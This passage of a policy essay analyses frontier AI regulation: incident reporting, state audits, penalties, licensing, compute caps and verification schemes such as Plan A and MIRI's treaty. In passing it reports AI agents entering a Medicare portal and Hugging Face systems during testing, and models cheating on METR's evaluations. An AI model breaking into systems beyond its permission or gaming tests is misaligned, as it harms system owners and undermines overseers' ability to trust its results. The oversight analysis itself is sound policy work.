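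The scope of the European reporting duty is also uncertain. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", a term that covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets its signatories deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain this, and recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

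LawAI also cites a breach in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has not said whether it told the European authorities. Australia planned a new regulator in November, after the breach. None of the four laws gives Australia a right to be told when an American company's agent enters one of its systems. A national regulator could require any developer that sells in Australia to report such entries. It would have more trouble imposing that duty on a developer with no Australian customers, whose agents could still reach Australian websites from abroad.

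### Who checks?

In California, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly plans for earthquakes and wildfires. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The Act gives neither of them the right to test a model or inspect a company's offices. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of a dedicated regulator among the law's main weaknesses.

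The public sees even less. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risks are exempt from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

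*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this design. It argues that acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. This makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but the statute relies much more on trust than on verification. The Carnegie report itself says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

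New York has gone further by creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so it could fill some of the gaps in the statute without new legislation. The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, get access to a model's source code, and test the model or appoint independent experts to test it.

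Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

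But the protection covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't mention outside evaluators. This could matter at OpenAI, where two former employees believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency agency, but it leaves out the auditors that its law will require. An engineer who takes a concern straight to the auditor would have to rely on another law for protection.

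### What would an auditor need to see?

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with the state's rules on frameworks and reports. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent requirement.

The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the Act, along with any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departures from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that follows a weak framework could still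 get a clean report, because the audit tests compliance with a framework the company wrote itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more thorough audit. Auditors would examine a model's internals, how the company trained it and divides computing power between projects, and records of who approved what. They would also interview staff. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, since harm can occur before any customer has access to a model.

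Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a single system. At Level 2, they have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 soon for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

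The cheating in METR's tests shows why the difference between levels matters. An auditor who sees only a final score has to trust the company's account of how it treated the cheating, while one with the raw records can recalculate the score. Neither can be sure that the company supplied every record, and only the highest level is meant to provide that assurance.

Timing is another problem for a yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer that releases a model every three months would release four between one Illinois audit and the next. The researchers suggest combining periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest.

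Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors for this work, both commercial and non-profit, who could form consortia when no single group has all the necessary expertise. A public-interest body would accredit and discipline them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American listed companies. The proposal deserves a little caution because some of its authors have a stake in it, though they are also the people most likely to know what current evaluations miss. The lead author, Miles Brundage, founded an institute to promote such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several co-authors work for groups that evaluate or insure AI.

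There are few independent experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, while one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. None of this is improper, and a regulator needs to recruit people who know the field. But with so few experts, auditors and officials will often judge former or future colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing.

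### Choosing the referee

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. It forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the joint business group Accenture runs with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture as Anthropic's auditor.

A company can choose a lenient auditor even if that auditor has no forbidden interest. Suppose five auditors have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% chance of detecting a serious failing. If an authority assigned one at random, the chance of missing the failing would be 30%. If the company knew the auditors' reputations and chose the most lenient, that chance would rise to 50%. Stricter auditors would then have a reason to become more lenient to win business.

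LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it has a stronger reason than an auditor to be strict. This could work well for break-ins and data theft, which happen often enough for insurers to set a price and cause losses small enough for them to cover. It is much less suitable for a pandemic, because an insurer that expects to go bankrupt either way has little reason to distinguish a terrible risk from a worse one.

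A simpler remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners do most of the checking at first. Accredited private verifiers would take on more later, and in the final phase the government would assign one to each type of risk. Companies would find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, but the government would first have to hire and keep capable examiners.

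### What does a violation cost?

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The figure rests on a single unnamed source, so the following results are only approximate. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, and a $1 million penalty as a share of that revenue is

525,600 × $1 million / $65 billion ≈ 8 minutes

A $3 million penalty for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 24 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A penalty of 3% of its annual revenue would be about $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The actual European maximum could be well below that, because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year and Anthropic has been growing very quickly.

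*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the state cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the Act took effect. Even the original $30 million penalty would have equalled about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

In the earlier model, a holder declares its capability only if the cost of declaring is less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose reporting an incident would delay a product and cost the developer $100 million in profit. A $1 million penalty would not make reporting worthwhile even if the state were certain to find out. With a $1.95 billion penalty, a detection chance of just over 5% would be enough. California can penalise each violation separately, but matching the lost profit would take about 100 violations, all certain to be detected.

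Besides facing a penalty, a company caught hiding an incident may lose customers and staff, and the attorney general can also pursue misleading statements about its safety. A $1 million penalty is more than 17 hours' revenue for a smaller developer that takes in $500 million a year, and its managers would probably notice it. But the penalty deters the richest companies least, and they are likely to have the most capable models. Tying the maximum to turnover would correct this without raising it for smaller companies.

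### Costs and conflicting rules

Compliance has a fixed cost, which burdens smaller companies most. If frameworks, reports and an audit cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, they would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and less than 0.01% at Anthropic. Large incumbents might therefore welcome rules that smaller competitors can barely afford to follow. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running the system, but neither Act specifies whether that share depends on a company's size.

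The revenue test answers much of this objection, because companies with revenue of $500 million or less escape the expensive duties. The leading developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53, so that law probably added little to their costs, though audits will add more. A company just above the line has a fair complaint, and legislators could phase in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion in revenue. Exempting more companies altogether would mean missing a greater number of dangerous models, so a cheaper audit for smaller companies seems better.

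The objection that state rules conflict has some basis in Washington's politics but less in the text of the laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), also from a law firm, says all three state laws use the same core template. According to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature then aligned the bill with California's SB 53.

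The remaining differences mostly create extra paperwork. A company can meet all three states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and it can publish the audit that only Illinois requires. California allows federal incident reporting to replace its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, and the other two states have similar clauses. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it included independent audits.

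International differences are harder to reconcile. The European compute threshold, for instance, is a tenth of the one the three states use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often held up legislation.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) thinks governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that structural constraints weaken their hold over developers working at a global frontier. He is right that a New York law can't bind a foreign laboratory with no business in the state, but it can bind one that wants customers there. Few of the largest developers would give up that market to avoid publishing a framework. A foreign model that anyone can download is harder to regulate, because its developer may have no local business to penalise.

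### Who can stop a release?

SB 53 gives California no power to block the release of a model. If a company honestly reported that its next model could help thousands of people make a biological weapon, and announced that it would release the model anyway, the state could publish an anonymised summary the following year. It could also sue if the release broke the company's own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection and calls for federal experts to have emergency powers to act when they learn of an imminent catastrophe.

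The first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act has no such ban. Developers in New York and Illinois may not operate without filing an ownership statement. This differs from a licence because neither law lets officials reject a complete and honest statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, which is about what Anthropic takes in as revenue every half second.

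Disclosure can still correct problems indirectly. Customers can leave, legislators can use the evidence to write stricter rules, and a company may fix a problem to avoid having to report it. These effects take months or years, so they are a reasonable answer to the Carnegie report's dilemma when a danger grows slowly, but a poor one when a finished model is about to be released for anyone to download.

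The European Commission can act faster. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power covers models on the European market, so it might not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them internally.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have been ordered under any of the four laws. SB 53 was the only state law in force, and it contains no power to suspend a model. The Commission could not enforce the European duties until August. Anthropic must have either suspended the model by its own decision or been ordered to do so under some other law.

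Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued that same month, was a possible new federal route. It created the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models, according to *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026). But an executive order directs federal agencies, and it cannot by itself give them power over a private company that Congress never granted. A compulsory suspension would therefore also have needed a statute to authorise it, such as one on export controls or national security.

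If officials can keep a model off the market, companies and the public need a way to challenge that decision. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes that any attempt to restrict a model come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it. Courts would have to move quickly, because a developer can lose its lead during a delay of a few months, but wrongly lifting a restriction may be impossible to undo.

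### Proposals in Congress

Several federal plans appeared within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the first group. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after the executive order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft of the Great American AI Act.

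In July Obernolte put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill to establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The bill would license "independent verification organizations", according to a Fortune article (2026) that supports it. These outside experts would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. That is harder to judge than whether the company followed its framework, which is what an Illinois auditor will check. The bill would also give outside checking a legal basis, which the White House Accord's promise of an external auditor lacks.

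The Fortune article argues that the bill would create a market for verification and attract engineers to the work. But that market may have too few buyers, because there may be only a handful of large developers. If one of them provides a third of a verifier's income, the verifier will find it hard to fail that client, even if it holds a government licence. The licensing authority would have to check the verifiers' work, and perhaps repeat some of it, to know whether models were passing because they were safe or because verifiers were afraid of losing clients.

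A federal law could also remove state powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that Congress should override state rules only where it replaces them with a strong federal system, and only for the functions that system takes over. It would allow private assurers a growing role, provided that the government approves them and can step in when they fail. On these terms, a weak federal law would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place, whereas a broad override could cancel it before the first audit is done.

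## How would licences and hard limits on computing power work?

The European Commission can recall a dangerous model, but only after its developer has released it, and by then other people may have copies. A licence requires the developer to satisfy an authority before releasing the model. A hard limit is stricter, because developers could not get permission to exceed a certain amount of computing power, whatever evidence of safety they offered. None of the four laws just described imposes either on AI models, although the United States already licenses exports of the chips that companies train them on.

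### What a licence would cover

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues describe two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would allow a company to offer a new model widely, much as a drug maker may sell a medicine after it passes its trials. A development licence would allow the company to train the model at all. They think a deployment licence may be inadequate on its own, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. A deployment licence would not have covered the internal test during which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

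To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it can protect the model file from theft, that it keeps a register of safety incidents, and that it assesses the risks before each new training run. The evidence for a deployment licence would come mainly from tests. The developer would look for dangerous abilities during training and straight after it, and would check how reliably the model does what its developer intends. Outside experts with enough time, money and access would then examine the model themselves. Anderljung and colleagues sort the possible results into four groups:

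| What the assessment finds | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| **No severe risk** | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release without extra restrictions |
| **No severe risk found, but much uncertainty** | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Release with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who gets the model file |
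| **Severe risks alongside safe uses** | An assistant that helps to develop vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them | Release with safeguards, identity checks and banned uses |
| **Severe risks that nobody can reliably reduce** | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft, and possibly deletion |

An authority that adopted this scheme would refuse a licence in the last row. It could later withdraw a licence, as bank regulators can, if the company stopped meeting the standards or if users found a dangerous ability that the tests had missed. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the authority would have to get the decision to license a downloadable model right the first time.

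In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing might be too heavy a burden for the AI systems of the time. They reserved it for activities where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical on its own scale is some evidence of such a risk, and the small penalties in state law are some evidence that weaker rules are inadequate.

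They also warn that officials who know less than the companies they regulate may end up serving those companies, and that regulation can strengthen the largest firms. Several of the paper's contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, all of which could easily afford a licence. The suggested remedies include subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before a former regulator can work for the industry.

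The United States may already have used a rough version of a deployment licence. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the government temporarily banned Claude Fable because it feared people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and let it return once Anthropic promised extra safeguards. If his account is right, officials refused permission and then granted it without a licensing law, which would at least have set a standard of evidence and given the company a right of appeal.

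### A licence to sell chips

The chip licence is much more developed. Until January 2026, an American company that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China faced a presumption that the government would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, changed this for certain chips. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the sale meets several conditions:

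- **Speed.** The chip's "total processing performance" must be below 21,000, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. That covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.
- **Supply.** The exporter must certify that enough chips remain for buyers in the United States, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.
- **Customers.** The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening of its own customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, adds that there must be safeguards on remote access, since a customer can use a chip without ever touching it.
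- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must verify the chip's performance and security before export.

The speed limit is another proxy threshold. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100, the chip that most proposals use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. The ceiling of 21,000 corresponds to about 1,310 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

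A company that wants to send the same chips to China from a third country, or pass them on within China, still faces a presumption of refusal, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*. This closes a loophole, as long as officials learn of the transfer.

The rule shows that a government can make chip sales depend on who the buyer is and what an independent laboratory finds. But the speed limit applies to each chip separately, and training a large model takes many chips. If a Chinese company bought 10,000 chips as fast as an H100 and ran them at 40% of full speed for 90 days, it could train a model with about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold. The government also has a financial reason to approve sales, since JD Supra reports that President Trump agreed to allow them in exchange for a 25% fee.

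### Two lines instead of one

Proposals for hard limits usually set two thresholds. Developers need permission to exceed the lower one, and nobody may exceed the upper one. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed such limits, as have Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors. The strictest detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this version as a draft treaty.

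| Proposal | Needs permission | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Aguirre** | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Training above 10^27 FLOP |
| **Miotti and co-authors** | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Training above 10^27 FLOP |
| **MIRI draft treaty** | Training above 10^22 FLOP, with registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalent chips | Training above 10^24 FLOP |
| **Plan A** | Owning AI chips or running a data centre that holds them | Models above a capability ceiling that rises over time |

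The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer would need permission under the first two proposals. Under MIRI's treaty, the training run would use 36 times the compute allowed by the cap, and the developer could train the model on only about 420 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, each took four or five times the 10^24 limit to train. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a truly dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They accept that the treaty would deprive the world of some useful AI, end the American lead, impose losses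 on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

### What sixteen chips can do

The registration threshold in MIRI's treaty makes sense once one works out what a small cluster can achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they run at 40% of full speed. Sixteen H100s then perform

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

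At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. An owner just below the registration threshold could therefore pass the level that needs permission within a month. Reaching the forbidden level would take years, which gives inspectors time to act.

Sixteen H100s cost $640,000 at Alexander's price of $40,000 each, so the owners are not ordinary households. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take about 325 chips, which cost $13 million. Twenty owners with almost sixteen chips each could reach that total together in about three months if they could link their machines efficiently, so inspectors would also have to look for pooling.

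### Plan A

Most proposals for caps describe a rule but not its consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year what would happen if governments adopted a cap. The group is best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI development goes badly wrong. It calls the new scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told Lawfare that ambitious plans often fail when someone works through how they would operate in practice.

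Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at its most basic, an arms control deal between the United States and China. Each country would regulate its own companies, and each could check what the other's were doing. The plan has five main parts:

1. **Registration.** Chip factories and their customers register with the government and admit inspectors. A customer needs further permission to resell chips.
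2. **Inspected data centres.** The two countries move nearly all AI chips, old and new, into secure sites that the other side can audit. Eventually, either government could halt the chips' work remotely at any time.
3. **A rising ceiling.** Both countries allow more capable models at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and spend about ten years using those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.
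4. **Open research.** A company may keep its finished model private but must publish how it made it.
5. **No new open-weight models.** After 2030, companies may no longer release new models for anyone to download, because nobody can keep safeguards on a downloaded copy. Existing ones stay legal.

The fourth part is meant to compensate for the fifth. If the methods are public, any company with enough permitted computing power can build a comparable model, so no government or company controls the only one. In the scenario, about ten companies in three to six countries have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power in 2035. Openness would also let outside researchers notice a dangerous line of research early.

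A rising ceiling needs a capability test, so it faces the same problems with cheating models and inconclusive trials. MIRI's fixed compute limit is cruder, but an inspector can check it without judging how capable a model is. The two plans also differ in how long they would last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that treaties rarely last, and that a fifty-year pause without progress would probably end in a new race. MIRI's treaty would last until researchers had solved the safety problem, which might take decades.

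### From the factory to the workload

Both plans depend on verification, since neither the United States nor China would stop building on the other's promise alone. Inspectors would have to track each chip from the factory to a data centre, then establish what it was being used for.

| Step | How inspectors would check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **New chips** | Inspect the factories and follow each shipment | Existing methods are enough if governments agree to use them |
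| **Existing chips** | Compare sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees | Existing methods should find most of them, but nobody has tried this on a rival state |
| **Data centres** | Visit and count the chips | Possible today with the host's consent |
| **Workloads** | Record traffic inside the data centre and check samples of it | At the research stage |
| **Remote shut-off** | Put a switch in each chip that either government can trigger | Still to be developed, though cruder switches could come sooner |

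The first step is the easiest because few companies can design or manufacture AI chips, and nearly all are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. Chips are also simpler to account for than the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, some of which sticks to the pipes.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how far satellite pictures can track their construction and operation. A picture can show a new building or cooling plant, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

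That distinction is the hardest to check, because the host has good reasons to keep inspectors away from its software. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes putting a simple device on the cables between chips that only collects evidence. A separate group of computers does the complicated checking. The host can put its own taps on everything that leaves the device to make sure it isn't leaking secrets, and inspectors from both sides can take apart the device's simple electronics.

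Suppose a host disguises 1% of its work as something permitted, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of the recorded work to check them against what the host declared. Rerunning 300 pieces gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. This works only if the record is complete, so the host must not be able to route traffic around the taps that record it.

Estimates of how long this would take vary. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that existing hardware can verify some agreements. It estimates that verifying rules on AI development in data centres would be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort to build and install special-purpose devices.

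The cost looks manageable. A summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. It estimates that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more, which is $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre.

### How much can stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Whether that is enough depends on the type of limit. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a round number for illustration, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. If one government hid them all in a single cluster and ran them at 40% of full speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in under five hours and 10^26 in about 20 days.

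One hidden cluster would therefore be a serious breach of MIRI's cap. It would be less of a problem under Plan A, which only has to keep secret projects well behind the open ones, and the open ones would have more than 60 times as many chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario's forecasters estimate that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how much the secret project can learn from others, and Plan A requires everyone else to publish their methods.

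### Ordinary owners

Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, compares its chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors, and pharmacies must also protect their stock from theft. A 30-day supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. He expects the chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year.

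His case is convincing for laptops and phones. The scenario estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and no one could assemble those in secret. The largest successful training run across scattered locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading runs, and even that used specialised AI chips. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would have governments tax the devices or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

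Alexander also points out that the January export rule already contains checks much like those in Plan A, and that hardly anyone called them dystopian. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the conditions apply to exports to China and Macau. An American company that buys the same chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't have to meet them.

The more serious worry concerns what people do with the chips. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A would make nearly all AI use physically accessible to governments as readable text. If people run their businesses, plan their political campaigns and design their products with AI, as the scenario expects, then whoever can read that traffic can read almost everything. Plan A does provide for some private use, in which companies keep no record of the conversation. But the review reports worldwide caps on how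 much computing can work this way:

| Treatment of users' data | Cap, in H100-equivalent chips |
|---|---|
| No records kept | 100,000 |
| Probably no records kept | 100 million |
| Records allowed | 100 billion |

If the world used all of its allowance, only about one-millionth of the computing would have the full guarantee. Nothing in the plan would force the United States or China to honour the guarantee even for that fraction.

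The comparison with medicines works for chip factories but not for data centres. A pharmacy database records that a patient bought Xanax, whereas a tap that exposes readable text could record what the patient asked an AI doctor. Alexander replies that people already live with such monitoring, and companies do read some conversations now. Before a shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report the attacker's ChatGPT account to the police. But a company that reads flagged messages has less power than a government with a tap on every data centre, and customers can leave a company.

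Some of this intrusion may be unnecessary. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know how much computing power a job uses and whether it is training a new model. They could perhaps learn both without reading anyone's messages. In the discussion below the review, one of Plan A's writers says the plan would still work fairly well if it allowed much more private use and dropped the ban on open-weight models. If governments ever adopt the plan, they should make both changes.

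### When training gets cheaper

Better training methods weaken any fixed limit on computing, and a hard cap would have to be lowered further than a reporting threshold. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then produce it in 18 days. To keep the original margin of five years, the authority would have to register anyone with a sixth of an H100, roughly the power of a high-end graphics card for video games, so a limit that at first covered a few hundred companies could end up covering teenagers with gaming computers.

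Astral Codex Ten concedes that once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, inspectors can't be sure they have found every such cluster, and an agreement that relies on verification no longer works. This is one reason Plan A is meant to be finished within a decade or two.

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research as well as chips. It would ban work that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Plan A would instead make research public, but would try to steer progress towards methods that need a lot of computing power and so are little help to small secret projects.

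Readers argued about this below the AI Futures Project's announcement. One said that free publication has driven most progress in AI, and that if a plan allows it to continue, someone will eventually find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another claimed that about 90% of progress in methods helps only those with large amounts of computing power. A third asked what secrecy would achieve if each country had officials in the other's laboratories, since both governments would learn of the efficient method and each could then use it without the other knowing.

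Nobody has good evidence on whether dangerous AI can be built with very little computing power. If it can, no limit on chips will hold for long, and a limit can at most give people time to prepare defences. Otherwise, a chip limit could last for decades. This uncertainty is a reason to build the verification equipment early, because chip controls are most useful while dangerous models still need thousands of chips.

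### Who gains from a limit?

A limit that binds only some developers gives the others an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they think another country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The treaty they propose therefore includes export controls and sanctions against states that stay out, and allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if those measures fail. Disruption could mean sabotage or air strikes, both of which have been used against Iran's enrichment plants.

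The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that people who want to count and cap AI treat it as a weapon, although it is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories and skilled people. Missile treaties limited objects that had one use and little commercial demand, whereas a cap on AI training would also hold back medicine and industry. The institute adds that China is behind in both models and chips, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

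Chinese officials seem to suspect the reverse. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Either suspicion is enough to prevent a treaty, even though they can't both be right.

Plan A assumes that China would want a deal because it would otherwise fall further behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, while China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A confident China may see no reason to open its data centres to a rival because of an eight-month gap. The plan's defenders answer that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Whichever country expects to lose should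 find a limit attractive, but both must be willing to sign at the same time.

### Who holds the switch?

An authority that can license every large AI model, or shut down every large data centre, would itself hold a dangerous capability. A licensing office could favour companies with friends in government, or refuse to license a model because it produces criticism of the president. Under MIRI's treaty, an executive council with two initial members, the United States and China, would control the agreement.

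Plan A spreads control more widely, but has little detail on how countries would settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while customers use them. American regulators think the method is unsafe, but Chinese regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario's general rule that training methods get banned if they are thought unsafe "by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

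The review objects that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with procedures. The remote switch makes the lack of procedures more dangerous, because either country could cripple the other's data centres and the victim would presumably do the same in return. Nuclear deterrence is steadier because governments can detect incoming missiles with radar. No instrument can measure whether a rival's AI project has become too dangerous, so a government would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to safety.

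One of the plan's writers replies that his team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better structure. He thinks even an agreement without one would be an improvement on having no visibility. That is probably true of the inspections but much less clear for the switch, which governments could leave out of a first agreement while they worked out the rules for using it.

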